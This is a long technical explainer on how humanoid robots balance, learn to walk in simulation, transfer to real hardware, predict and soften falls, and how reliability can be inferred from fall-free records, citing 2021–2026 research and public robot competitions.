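The vector $q$ contains the joint angles and the position and orientation of the body. $M$ describes how the robot's mass is distributed, and $n$ contains gravity and the forces caused by the motion. $u$ contains the joint torques, and the zero stands for the six movements that no motor drives. Each $f_i$ is a contact force, and $C_i$ converts it into its effect on the joints and body.

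At every update, the controller searches for torques and contact forces that satisfy this equation and come as close as possible to the planned motion. It rejects any solution in which a foot would pull on the floor, exceed the friction limit or need pressure outside the sole, and it can also impose limits on the joints. If the robot cannot meet every goal at once, the controller gives priority to the more important ones. TORO's controller runs 1,000 times a second and puts the horizontal motion of the centre of mass ahead of posture, so the robot bends at the hips after a hard push without an explicit instruction to do so.

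Engineers have also used full-body models to predict when a robot can avoid falling. *Stability region based analysis of walking and push recovery control* (2021) calculates the positions and speeds from which a humanoid can balance without moving its feet, and those from which it can complete a step, given the limits of its joints and motors. The analysis covers only forward and backward motion in a vertical plane.

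Whole-body control removes most of the pendulum model's simplifications but depends on a good model of the robot and the ground. If the controller has the wrong friction coefficient or treats a raised foot as if it were on the floor, it solves precisely for conditions that don't match the real ones. Learned policies have since taken over much of this work. Scott Kuindersma, who spent years at Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that modelling a leg as an inverted pendulum had "gone by the wayside".

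Some researchers still use the pendulum model, as Kyriakopoulos and colleagues did in November 2026. Learned policies are also limited by the robot's feet, friction and reach. Schuller and colleagues suggest applying their analysis to recordings of robots running learned policies, to find out which forces were available after a push and why the robots reacted as they did.

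## Walking learned in simulation, and the gap to real ground

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error instead of deriving it from written equations of motion. Software tries out movements on a simulated robot, scores each one with a number called a reward, and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The robot falls thousands of times during training, so engineers train the policy in a physics simulator and then copy the finished network to the real machine. But the policy has been trained only on simulated floors and motors, which always differ somewhat from the real ones.

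### The training loop

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, by running 4,096 simulated copies of it at once. Their loop is typical:

1. Each copy receives a random command, such as "walk forward at 0.5 metres per second". It follows the current policy for 24 steps of 20 milliseconds, with some random variation in its actions.
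2. The simulator calculates a reward for every step.
3. A second network estimates how much reward each situation usually leads to, and the software compares this with what happened.
4. Training makes the actions that did better than the estimate more likely and the others less likely. It limits how far an action's probability can shift in one update, to about 20%, because a large change could undo earlier learning.

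Dao and Fern repeated this 20,000 times, for a total of almost two billion steps, or about 15 months of walking. Training takes much less time on a modern graphics card. In *AGILE*, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk over rough ground in about ten hours on a single card.

The training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 61% of its value, and one five seconds away for 8%.

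In the humanoid training of Zhu and colleagues, the reward for moving at the commanded velocity $v^*$ is

$$2\,e^{-\lvert v^* - v \rvert^2 / 0.25}$$

A robot that misses its target velocity by 0.1 metres per second gets 1.92 points per step, and one that misses by 0.5 gets 0.74. The robot also gets 3 points per step for staying up, and loses points for jerky movements, sliding feet and heavy use of the motors. The trial ends if its torso touches anything or it tilts by more than about 57 degrees.

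Policies often learn to score well without doing what the engineers wanted. A robot told to walk at 0.5 metres per second would collect 3.74 of the 5 points available from these two terms by standing still, so Zhu and colleagues subtract points for waiting. With random speed and turning commands, robots can also learn to spin on the spot in front of an obstacle instead of crossing it. Zhu and colleagues prevented this by aiming the commands at flat patches of ground that the robot could reach. Without this change, success at climbing onto a high platform fell from 100% to 12% in simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that if the penalties for walking outweigh the rewards, the policy learns to fall over at once, because a fall ends the penalties. They adjust the reward at the moment of a fall so that falling always scores worse than carrying on.

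### Varying the physics

Engineers never know the exact masses of a robot's parts, the friction of every floor or the delay in every motor. In domain randomisation, they choose a range for each of these quantities and give every simulated robot its own random values. If $\mu$ stands for one set of values and $P$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim P}\left[\,J(\theta, \mu)\,\right]$$

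which is the policy with the highest average reward over the whole range. For the Unitree G1, *HuMBLE* varies the friction of a stationary foot from 0.6 to 1.3 and the masses of the body parts from 10% below to 15% above their nominal values. It also gives the robot sudden pushes that change its speed by up to 0.3 metres per second in each horizontal direction.

When the range is too narrow, the policy can depend on details that hold only in the simulator. The first *HuMBLE* policy for the G1 learned to walk with stiff ankles. This worked on the simulator's flat floor, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot came down at an unexpected angle. The developers added random bumps to the simulated ground, which exposed the policy to many more ankle angles.

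Training on too wide a range of simulated conditions makes the robot overly cautious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that long strides earn 10 points on a floor with good grip and nothing on a slippery one, where the robot falls, while short strides earn 7 on both. If 10% of the simulated floors are slippery, long strides average 9 points, so the policy takes long strides everywhere and falls on every slippery floor. If 40% are slippery, long strides average only 6, so it takes short strides everywhere, even on dry concrete. Maximising the average score does not guarantee safety in rare cases, and including more of those cases in training makes the robot slower in common ones.

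Dao and Fern point out that wider randomisation ranges also slow training, and that engineers usually randomise only fixed quantities such as mass, which cannot reproduce an error that changes as a joint moves.

### Adapting to the floor

A policy that could tell the floors apart would take long strides on dry floors and short strides on slippery ones. If 40% of the floors were slippery, it would average 8.8 points. The robot has no sensor for friction or for the exact mass of its load, but its recent motion contains clues. For example, if a leg lags behind its target more than usual, the robot may be carrying something heavy.

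Teacher-student training is one way to use such clues. Engineers first train a teacher policy that receives facts available only in simulation, such as the friction and true height of the ground. They then train a student policy to choose the same actions from sensor readings alone, usually including a short history of past readings. As in DAgger, the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the corrections.

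*HuMBLE* uses a teacher and student for a different purpose, to make a robot walk like a person. Its teacher receives full-body target poses from about three hours of recorded human movement, and its student receives only sensor readings and a commanded velocity. When the researchers trained a policy without the teacher, its joint-position errors were 71% larger over three of the simulated movements. On a fourth, sidestepping, the robot took a few steps and then almost stopped.

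Other systems train a separate network to estimate the physical conditions, or a compressed description of them, and feed the estimate to the policy as the robot walks. Dao and Fern argue that this is less adaptive than it sounds, because the policy itself stays fixed and can handle only the range of conditions covered in training. The evidence needed for the estimate can also come too late. A wet floor and a dry one produce the same joint readings until a foot slides, and by then the robot may have only a few tenths of a second to recover.

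In 2021, Jonah Siekmann and colleagues showed that a two-legged robot could climb real stairs without a camera or lidar. They trained a policy for the robot, an armless machine called Cassie, on simulated stairs of random sizes. Cassie used recent readings from its joints and body to adjust its steps. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues showed that gaps are harder for a blind robot, because it can feel a gap only after a foot has gone into it.

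### When the ground is not what it looks like

With a camera or lidar, the robot can lift its foot before it reaches a step. Many systems store what the sensor records in a terrain map, a grid of ground heights around the robot, and give the policy the heights near each foot. The map can be wrong in several ways:

- In tall grass, the sensor measures the tops of the blades, so the map shows a solid ledge where the foot will find nothing.
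- Fresh snow has a clear surface that gives way under the robot's weight.
- A depth camera may record the floor below a glass step, so the map shows a hole where there is firm support.
- The software places each scan using its estimate of where the robot is. If the estimated height rises by three centimetres between two scans, a flat floor gains a three-centimetre step where they meet.

Grass can cause a large error in the mapped height of the ground. If a foot descends at 0.4 metres per second and the ground is 20 centimetres lower than the map shows, the foot lands half a second late. In the pendulum model of a tall humanoid, the distance between the capture point and the standing foot would grow about fivefold in that time if the robot did nothing else to recover.

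Speed makes mapping harder too. A robot running at 2.5 metres per second moves 25 centimetres during a lidar sweep that takes a tenth of a second, and the software has to correct every point for that movement.

In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal to cope with inaccurate maps. They added noise and offsets to the maps during training, and the policy learned to rely on what the robot sensed through its legs when that conflicted with the map. ANYmal completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. But a four-legged robot can stay upright after a bad step more easily than a two-legged one.

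Zhu and colleagues avoid map drift by not building a map. Their humanoid policy receives eight recent depth images, each only 32 by 18 pixels. During training, they add noise, blur and missing patches to the simulated images, delay them by one frame, and sometimes replace an entire image with noise. This prepares the policy for poor images, but not for accurate images of surfaces that cannot bear weight, because all the terrains in training were hard. The physical robot ran on a grassy slope, so short grass may cause little trouble, but that does not show whether it could handle deep snow or a glass stair. The robot's only camera faces forward, so it cannot see the ground behind it or to its sides.

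### Stair edges

A robot that measures a stair correctly may still step in the wrong place because of how it was trained in simulation. Training rewards low effort, which favours short steps, and these often land on the nearest edge. An edge that reliably supports the foot in simulation may not do so on a real stair, as Zhu and colleagues found when their robot slipped.

To discourage this, they wrote software that finds sharp edges in the simulated terrain. They filled each simulated foot with points and subtracted reward whenever those points entered the zone around an edge, with a larger penalty for a fast-moving foot. The table compares policies trained with and without this penalty and gives the average share of the foot that rested on the terrain in simulation.

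| Terrain | Simulated success, with / without penalty | Foot supported in simulation, with / without | Success on the robot, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% / 100% | 77% / 68% | 10 of 10 / 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.95% / 99.82% | 67% / 50% | 10 of 10 / 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 100% / 99.94% | 84% / 21% | 8 of 10 / 3 of 10 |
| Small box | 99.09% / 93.17% | 81% / 70% | not reported |

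Over the three terrains tested on hardware, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with the penalty and 17 of 30 without it. If the penalty had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur in about one in a thousand such experiments. The difference is barely visible in the simulated success rates, but it is visible in the share of the foot that was supported. Without the penalty, that share fell most on the gap and least on the way upstairs, and the real robot's success rate fell in the same order. Three terrains are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that engineers should check how a simulated robot succeeds as well as how often.

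The simulated and physical tests also used different policies and courses. The simulated results came from one general policy. On hardware, Zhu and colleagues used separate versions with extra training for stairs, platforms and running, and the robot had to stop and stand before switching between them. The physical robot managed platforms up to 32 centimetres high and gaps of 50 centimetres, while the team's simulated comparison of methods used 40-centimetre platforms and 60-centimetre gaps.

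In a longer test, the robot walked for four minutes over several staircases and flat stretches without falling or needing help. This is encouraging because a single bad step could have ended the run, but a robot that fell once every ten minutes on average would still get through four minutes about two times in three. A person chose the robot's speed and direction throughout, and Zhu and colleagues say their results do not establish that the robot is safe to use unsupervised around people.

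### Correcting the simulator

Some failures on hardware come from simple mistakes. Zhao and colleagues mention joints that turn the wrong way in the simulator, and software that lists the joints in a different order from the robot. They check each joint with a slider before training and run the finished policy in a second simulator before trying it on the robot.

Motors are a harder problem. A basic simulator assumes that a motor immediately delivers the torque set by the spring-and-damper rule. Real motors have friction, delays and limits that depend on their speed. If a knee turns at five radians a second and its angle reading is 20 milliseconds old, the reading is wrong by 0.1 radians. With the AgiBot X2's knee stiffness setting of 120, that error makes the spring term wrong by 12 newton-metres.

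In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich recorded how ANYmal's motors behaved, trained a network to predict their torque, and put it in the simulator. Dao and Fern note that such methods often need torque measurements that many robots cannot provide. Newer motors reduce the problem because their torque is easier to predict. According to Quanta Magazine, those that Sangbae Kim pioneered at MIT convert electric current into force with little error and give way slightly on impact. Kim says that robots with conventional motors broke when a policy went wrong.

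Dao and Fern's own method, from April 2026, corrects a simulator using only joint readings and the policy's actions. The obvious approach would be to give the real and simulated robots the same commands and compare them moment by moment. But a tiny difference in the first step soon puts the two out of time, even if the simulator is nearly right. Dao and Fern therefore ignore the order of the readings and compare how often each value occurs. For one joint, they sort $n$ readings from the robot, $x_{(i)}$, and $n$ from the simulator, $y_{(i)}$, and calculate

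$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert x_{(i)} - y_{(i)} \rvert$$

If the robot's knee angles were 10, 20 and 30 degrees and the simulator's were 12, 21 and 36, $W$ would be 3 degrees. The method calculates $W$ for the position, speed and target of every joint and adds up the results. An optimiser then tries many versions of the simulator to find one with a small total, and the policy trains further in that version.

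The correction has to suit the error. In tests between two simulators, adjusting the joints' friction and inertia worked well when the simulators differed in those quantities, but made the policy far worse when they differed by a spring on one leg. Small networks that add a corrective torque to each joint handled the spring but gave no benefit in the simpler case.

For the tests on a physical Go2, Dao and Fern chose the corrective networks and collected 64 recordings of four seconds each, just over four minutes in all. In one test they tied a spring to a hind leg, and in the other the robot walked only on its hind legs. The table shows how far the robot was from where it should have been after four seconds, combining the errors along and across its path.

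| Command | Spring, before | Spring, after | Hind legs, before | Hind legs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2.06 m | 0.31 m | 0.69 m | 0.05 m |
| Backward | 2.19 m | about 0.4 m | 0.40 m | 0.04 m |
| Sideways, one way | failed | 0.24 m | 0.32 m | 0.18 m |
| Sideways, other way | 0.94 m | 0.54 m | 1.30 m | 0.20 m |
| Turning, one way | 0.15 m | 0.07 m | 0.18 m | 0.10 m |
| Turning, other way | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.03 m | 0.29 m |

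Dao and Fern measured the positions by hand, to within about five centimetres in each direction, so the smallest changes mean little. The large changes are convincing, especially given how little data was used. One turn on the hind legs got worse, so improving the overall match can still make a particular movement less accurate.

The method failed on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. With the original policy, Digit walked backwards in simulation, but the real robot fell on every attempt. The recordings therefore contained no valid backward walking. The optimiser could not find a version of the simulator that reproduced the fall, and Digit fell in the same way with the retrained policies.

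Adding the falls to the data would not have solved this. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, and its policy gives erratic commands because training trials end before it learns how to respond. The optimiser could also match the recordings by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason. A method that learns from a robot's mistakes therefore works best when the robot stays upright after making them. The Go2 could drift two metres off course and still supply four seconds of usable walking data, but Digit supplied none in the direction where its simulator was most wrong.

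### Three humanoids and simulated pushes

Learned policies can make humanoids walk backwards, despite Digit's failure. In October 2026, *HuMBLE* reported hardware tests on the Unitree G1 and two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, called R1 and D1. When Atlas R1 was commanded to walk backwards at 1.5 metres per second, it was off by 0.21 metres per second on hardware and 0.23 in simulation. For most commands to this robot, the two errors differed by less than about 0.05 metres per second.

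The other robots had some larger gaps. When Atlas D1 was commanded to walk forward at 0.4 metres per second, its error was 0.03 metres per second in simulation and 0.20 on hardware, half the commanded speed. When it stepped to one side at 1 metre per second, the error rose from 0.05 in simulation to 0.24 on hardware. These errors matter more in a crowded room than on an empty floor, because when the planner commands a small movement, the robot may make a larger or smaller one.

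*HuMBLE* tested resistance to pushes only in simulation, pushing all three robots for 0.2 seconds from different directions as they stood, walked forward and sidestepped. Atlas R1 stayed up after pushes as strong as 1,400 newtons in the most favourable directions. If the robot weighs about 90 kilograms, a push that strong would change its speed by about 3 metres per second with nothing resisting it. The sudden pushes in training changed its speed by at most 0.5 metres per second in each horizontal direction. The policy therefore seems able to recover from much stronger pushes than those it trained on, at least in simulation.

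Foot position matters as much as the strength of the push. When walking forward, Atlas R1 withstood stronger pushes from the front and back than from the side. When sidestepping, it withstood stronger pushes from the side because its stance was wider. On all three robots, a policy trained without human movement data did about as well as one trained with it, so walking more like a person did not noticeably reduce their stability.

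The developers repeated the push tests in a second simulator that they had checked against hardware, so the results are less likely to come from an error in one simulator. But recovering from a hard push depends on grip, and throughout training the simulated feet had a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, even while sliding. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the robot would handle a push on a wet floor.

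All the *HuMBLE* policies are for flat ground, and none uses a camera. The G1's estimate of its own speed can drift outdoors, so the developers trained another version that doesn't use this estimate. That version is more stable outdoors but follows the commanded speed less accurately.

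## Falling, limiting the damage and getting up

No policy can keep a humanoid upright against every push, and none can do so once the leg motors lose power. The robot's software therefore has to manage falls as well as prevent them. It must predict when a fall is unavoidable, switch from walking to a protective movement, land on parts that can take the impact, stand up and resume the task. The software has little time for the first three steps. In *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a kicked humanoid took an average of 0.7 seconds to fall sideways, 0.8 forwards and 1.4 onto its back.

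### The energy of a fall

A robot of mass $m$ whose centre of mass drops by a height $\Delta h$ releases an energy of

$$E = m g\,\Delta h$$

The Tiangong 3.0, the robot that Fu and colleagues kicked, weighs 64.5 kilograms and is 1.70 metres tall. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram weight dropped from five metres.

Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy and doubles the distance it falls, so the fall releases sixteen times as much energy, while the cross-sections that carry the load grow only fourfold. Real robots do not follow these ratios exactly, but the trend holds. A Unitree G1 is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, so a fall in the same proportions releases about 210 joules. The Tiangong is 31% taller, and its fall releases 2.4 times as much.

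The damage depends on how quickly the robot stops. The average force is roughly the energy divided by the stopping distance, so absorbing 500 joules over 2 centimetres takes about 25,000 newtons, while absorbing them over 20 centimetres takes about 2,500. Landing on arms that bend helps because it lengthens the stopping distance.

For a bystander, the height at which the robot hits them matters too. If a rigid, uniform pole of length $L$ topples without its foot slipping, its tip passes height $y$ at a speed of

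$$v = \sqrt{3g(L-y)}$$

A falling 1.7-metre pole would hit an adult's shoulder, 1.5 metres up, at 2.4 metres per second, and a child's head, 1 metre up, at 4.5 metres per second. These speeds are only a guide to how hard a humanoid would hit, because a humanoid bends and its mass is distributed differently.

### When to give up on balance

Switching to a protective movement puts the robot on the ground even if it could have recovered. Let $p$ be the probability that it will fall if the walking policy stays in control, $U$ the cost of an unprotected fall and $P$ the cost of a protected one. Switching is worthwhile when

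$$pU > P, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{P}{U}$$

If a protective movement cuts the damage from a fall to a third, the software should switch to it once a fall is more than 33% likely. But some harm is the same in any fall, such as a dropped load or an injured bystander. If the damage is 9 without protection ($U$) and 3 with it ($P$), and this harm adds 12 to both, the threshold rises to 71%. Waiting makes the prediction more certain but leaves less time for the protective movement, so $P$ rises towards $U$.

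Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a small network to make this prediction for a G1 from its tilt, rotation and joint readings. They identified six causes of falls in hardware experiments and reproduced them in simulation:

- sensor noise, at two to ten times the level used in training
- a push that changes the body's speed by up to 2 metres per second
- a slip, in which the standing foot suddenly moves at 1 metre per second
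- a trip over obstacles up to 15 centimetres high
- a delay of up to 200 milliseconds between sensing and acting
- a mismatch between the robot and its model, such as joints with a fifth of their expected stiffness

Each simulated run combined one to three of these causes. The team generated 81,920 runs, including recoveries and falls, and kept 16,384 of them for validation. They labelled the first two-thirds of a fall as safe and the last moments before impact as falling. They left the stretch between out of training because the change from a recoverable stumble to an unavoidable fall is gradual.

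The table shows how the choice of those last moments changed the result. The final column is calculated for a network that makes 50 predictions a second with a constant error rate.

| Part labelled as falling | Stable moments wrongly flagged | Warning before impact | Wrong flags per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s | 72 |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s | 108 |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s | 288 |
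| Last third of the run, with nothing ignored | 4.1% | 1.22 s | 7,380 |

(The paper's text links the 0.41-second warning to the 0.1-second label, but its table gives the 0.2-second one.)

Swinging an arm through 90 degrees at five radians a second takes 0.31 seconds, slightly longer than the shortest warning. The longest warning leaves ample time, but false alarms would make the robot repeatedly throw itself to the floor. Even 72 false alarms an hour would make a robot useless if each one caused a fall. The rate should be much lower in ordinary walking, because the simulated robots were under constant disturbance and false alarms tend to come in clusters. The physical G1 raised no false alarms in controlled push tests, though Meng and colleagues do not say how many pushes they tested.

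The predictor also depends on how the robot normally moves, so the team had to retrain it when they switched to a walking policy with a different gait.

### What a protective movement saves

When the predictor flags a fall, a second policy takes control of the robot. In training, this policy lost 1,000 times as much reward for a given force on the head or hands as for the same force on the shins or shoulders. The robot learned to fold its legs so that its pelvis lands first, roll onto its torso, brace with its elbows and flip its hands out of the way. It also twists its waist by 180 degrees, which a person can't do.

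Meng and colleagues compared this policy with simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Protected parts hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy carries on | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Motors only resist movement (damping) | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The paper's main results, reductions of 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque, are relative to the walking policy. Damping is a fairer baseline, since it takes only a simple command to the motors. Compared with damping, the reductions are still large, at 59% and 57%. Even in a protected fall, the most heavily loaded joint experienced 2.5 times its maximum rated torque on average, although the team argues that motors can withstand this briefly.

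On the physical G1, the team reported impulse, which is force multiplied by time. Peak impulse over a tenth of a second was 22% lower than with damping, fairly close to the 18% reduction in a similar measure in simulation. But a soft landing can spread the same impulse over a longer time, so the hardware result does not confirm the much larger reductions in force.

The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. Handling a fall on stairs, where a robot can keep tumbling, would require a camera and different training. The policy also needs working motors, and loss of power is not among the six causes. Its reward doesn't account for people nearby, so a robot that braces with an outstretched arm may protect its head but hit someone standing beside it.

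### Getting up and carrying on

Some newer systems use one policy to walk or balance, fall and get up, so they need no separate predictor to decide when to switch. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy for the G1 from films of five human falls. They kept only a few key poses from each fall, and the policy learned the movements between them in simulation, with penalties for hard impacts. In one demonstration, they cut the motors' torque for half a second, and the robot regained its balance without falling.

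With the new policy, the physical robot got up in all ten attempts on a flat mat and in eight of ten on slippery plastic sheets. With the manufacturer's own controller, which replays a fixed movement, it got up in all ten attempts on the mat and seven of ten on the sheets. These are too few attempts to show that the new policy is better at getting up. The team argues that a fixed movement cannot suit every fallen posture, which is plausible, but testing it would require more postures.

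An older learned policy, HoST, got up in 99.4% of simulated attempts on flat ground but in only one of ten attempts on the real mat. Rival researchers ran this comparison, and another implementation might do better, but the sim-to-real gap here is large. The new policy had trouble with unfamiliar ground even in simulation, where it got up in 93% of attempts on uneven terrain like that in its training but in 56% on wavy terrain it had not been trained on. With a 20-kilogram load, it got up in only 21% of attempts.

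A robot on a slope can stand up to its full height with its feet badly placed, then slide downhill and fall again. In *UniReLo*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore rewarded a simulated G1 for reaching a stance from which it could walk, using a reward that accounted for the slope, slipping feet and the position of the robot's weight. In their stricter test, a recovery counts only if the robot gets up, walks at the commanded speed and does not fall again.

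The simulated robot passed this test in 98% of trials on flat ground, 97% on gravel, 93% on a 10-degree slope and 89% on a 15-degree slope, with 3,000 trials on each surface. It had trained on all four surfaces. The physical robot also recovered outdoors on grass, gravel and both slopes, but the team does not report the number of trials or the success rate. When the team removed the terrain guidance from training, the physical robot sometimes rose to the target height and then toppled because its feet were in the wrong place.

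Fu and colleagues provide the fullest account of what happens to a large robot. They kicked the Tiangong 68 times, without measuring the force:

| Robot's activity | Kicks | Stayed up | Fell and recovered | Hardware protection cut in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Running | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The policy recovered from all 38 falls in which it stayed in control. Four of those falls interrupted walking or running, and the robot resumed its commanded motion after each one. In a subset of 30 recoveries, getting up took an average of 2.6 seconds. But in nine of the 68 trials, the hardware protection ended the policy's control. If each of those counts as a failure to get up, the success rate is 38 of 47, or 81%. That figure is more relevant for a robot working alone, because someone would have to come and restart it.

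Combining the skills made the walking less precise. In simulation, a policy trained without examples of human movement followed the commanded speed more closely, with an error of 0.07 metres per second compared with the new policy's 0.13. But it failed every test that began with the robot lying on the ground, and it got up and resumed its motion after only 8% of hard pushes. HoST got up faster than the new policy, in 1.6 seconds compared with 2.0, but its joints did 10,700 joules of work, including braking, compared with 3,100. Lifting the robot's weight by 0.8 metres takes only about 500 joules. Much of the rest becomes heat, which many humanoids already dissipate poorly.

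### Falls in public

Twenty-three teams took robots through a mock disaster site in California in June 2015 for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. The course included a door, rubble and stairs, and DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link to the operators. Many robots fell, and teams later traced several falls to operator mistakes. Most of the robots that fell had to wait for people to lift them, but CHIMP, from Carnegie Mellon University, got up by itself. The winner, South Korea's DRC-HUBO, avoided some of the risk of falling by kneeling and rolling on wheels.

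Humanoids now cover much longer distances. In April 2025, 21 humanoids started the first Beijing half marathon for robots and six finished, according to *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026). *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout and that all six finishers took more than two and a half hours.

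A year later, 105 teams entered, and about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026). The winner, a Lightning robot made by the phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. A remote-controlled Lightning finished sooner, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, even though it hit a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish and people had to help it up. The rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so its official time was almost 58 minutes. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) describes the robot that fell as the winner, probably because several Honor robots were called Lightning.

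Sega's *Робот подобри световния рекорд в полумаратона* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, adds that one robot fell on the starting line and another collapsed after finishing. Teams could change batteries during the race. These reports describe individual mishaps, but estimating a fall rate would require the number of falls and the distance covered for all 105 teams.

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, involved 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). One of them, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, but stopping was harder. At that average speed, a 64.5-kilogram robot has about 4,300 joules of kinetic energy, more than eight times what it would release by falling over. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, it would need almost 14 metres to stop, even if it used all the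 available grip.

Some robot sprinters ran into the wall at the end of the track (Yicai Global, *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails*, 2026). A robot nearly broke in half in a crash during training. It failed to slow down and hit a padded wall, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot Snaps In Half After Full-Speed Crash At 'Robot Olympics' Training* (2026). Mullick's *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (2026) describes what is probably the same crash, but says the robot, a Unitree H1, veered off course into equipment. In the weightlifting final, another robot lost its balance and fell onto the judges' table (NDTV, *Weightlifting Robot Loses Balance, Crashes Into Judges' Table*, 2026).

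Viewers tend to put all such accidents down to poor balance, but the evidence for a cause is often thin:

| Event | What happened | What is known of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 half marathon | Robots tripped over kerbs | Lost balance after a trip; a recognition or operator error may have led to it |
| 2026 half marathon | Robots overheated and smoked | Hardware |
| 2026 half marathon | A robot veered off course as a buggy passed | Probably perception or navigation |
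| 2026 half marathon | Remote-controlled Lightning hit a barricade | Unknown; could be the operator, the radio link or the robot |
| August 2026 Games | Failures on the obstacle course | Mostly balance, timing and coordination, according to a Unitree engineer |
| August 2026 Games | Sprinters hit the end wall | Could not brake in time |
| August 2026 Games | Robots collapsed at the starting pistol | Unknown |
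| August 2026 Games | Weightlifter fell onto the judges' table | Lost balance under load; underlying fault unknown |
| Training for the Games | Sprinter nearly broke in half | Unknown |

### From demonstrations to daily work

Repeated work reveals faults that a demonstration may not. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told Understanding AI (2026) about robots that had worked for some time and then began to fall whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching pulled a cable loose. The cable reconnected when the robot stood up, so the robot seemed fine. Fu and colleagues' robot walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes in total without a fall, or about 1,200 steps at two steps a second. A half marathon takes more than ten thousand steps, so it is a more demanding test for this kind of fault.

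Heat limits working time as well. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis says that a G1 can now work for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes of rest. That makes it available 33% to 60% of the time. Researchers who controlled a G1 remotely in 2025 found that it shut down and collapsed if they ran it for too long. Better balance software would not have helped, because a robot whose motors have shut down can neither balance nor brace itself. An emergency stop that cuts the power has the same effect.

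Companies currently protect people from falling humanoids mainly by keeping people away or making the robot softer. Agility's humanoids work inside safety enclosures, though the company plans to let them work near people by having them slow or stop when someone comes close. 1X, which wants to put humanoids in homes, has made its robot light and compliant so that a fall does less harm, but it still excludes families with young children from its test programme. Other manufacturers use wheels, which keep a robot upright without power but cannot climb stairs.

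Developers disagree about how much the public events show. After the Games, Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, said that people could no longer outrun or outfight robots, and that control of movement had reached a respectable level. Tang Jian, whose organisation built the winning sprinter, gave current humanoids 60 points out of 100 and said the other 40 depend on stable operation over long periods.

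Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people assume a robot that dances can do everything else a dancing person can, and that some start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years.

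The sceptics are right that an employer has to plan for a robot's worst runs, which a sprint record doesn't measure. However, Hurst's company competes with some of the firms he criticises, and Brooks's rule describes the past. The number of falls per working hour would allow a direct comparison, but none of the companies in Understanding AI's account gives it.

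## How much evidence it takes to show that a machine is reliable

If a company reported that its humanoid had never fallen at work, the claim would mean little without the number of hours the robot had worked. A robot that falls once a day on average will usually get through any given hour without a fall. Similarly, the fact that a car has not yet killed anyone means little without the distance it has driven. In both cases, a short calculation shows how much a clean record proves.

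### What a clean record rules out

Suppose failures happen independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour or per mile. The chance of having none in $n$ hours or miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

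This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may also be far lower, but we can't tell that from the record alone.

The hiking humanoid's four minutes without a fall are a fifteenth of an hour, so the upper limit is 45 falls an hour, or one every 80 seconds. To bring the limit down to one fall per 1,000 hours, a developer would need 3,000 hours without a fall, which would take ten robots working eight hours a day about 38 days. If one robot fell once in that time, the limit would rise to about 1.6 falls per 1,000 hours.

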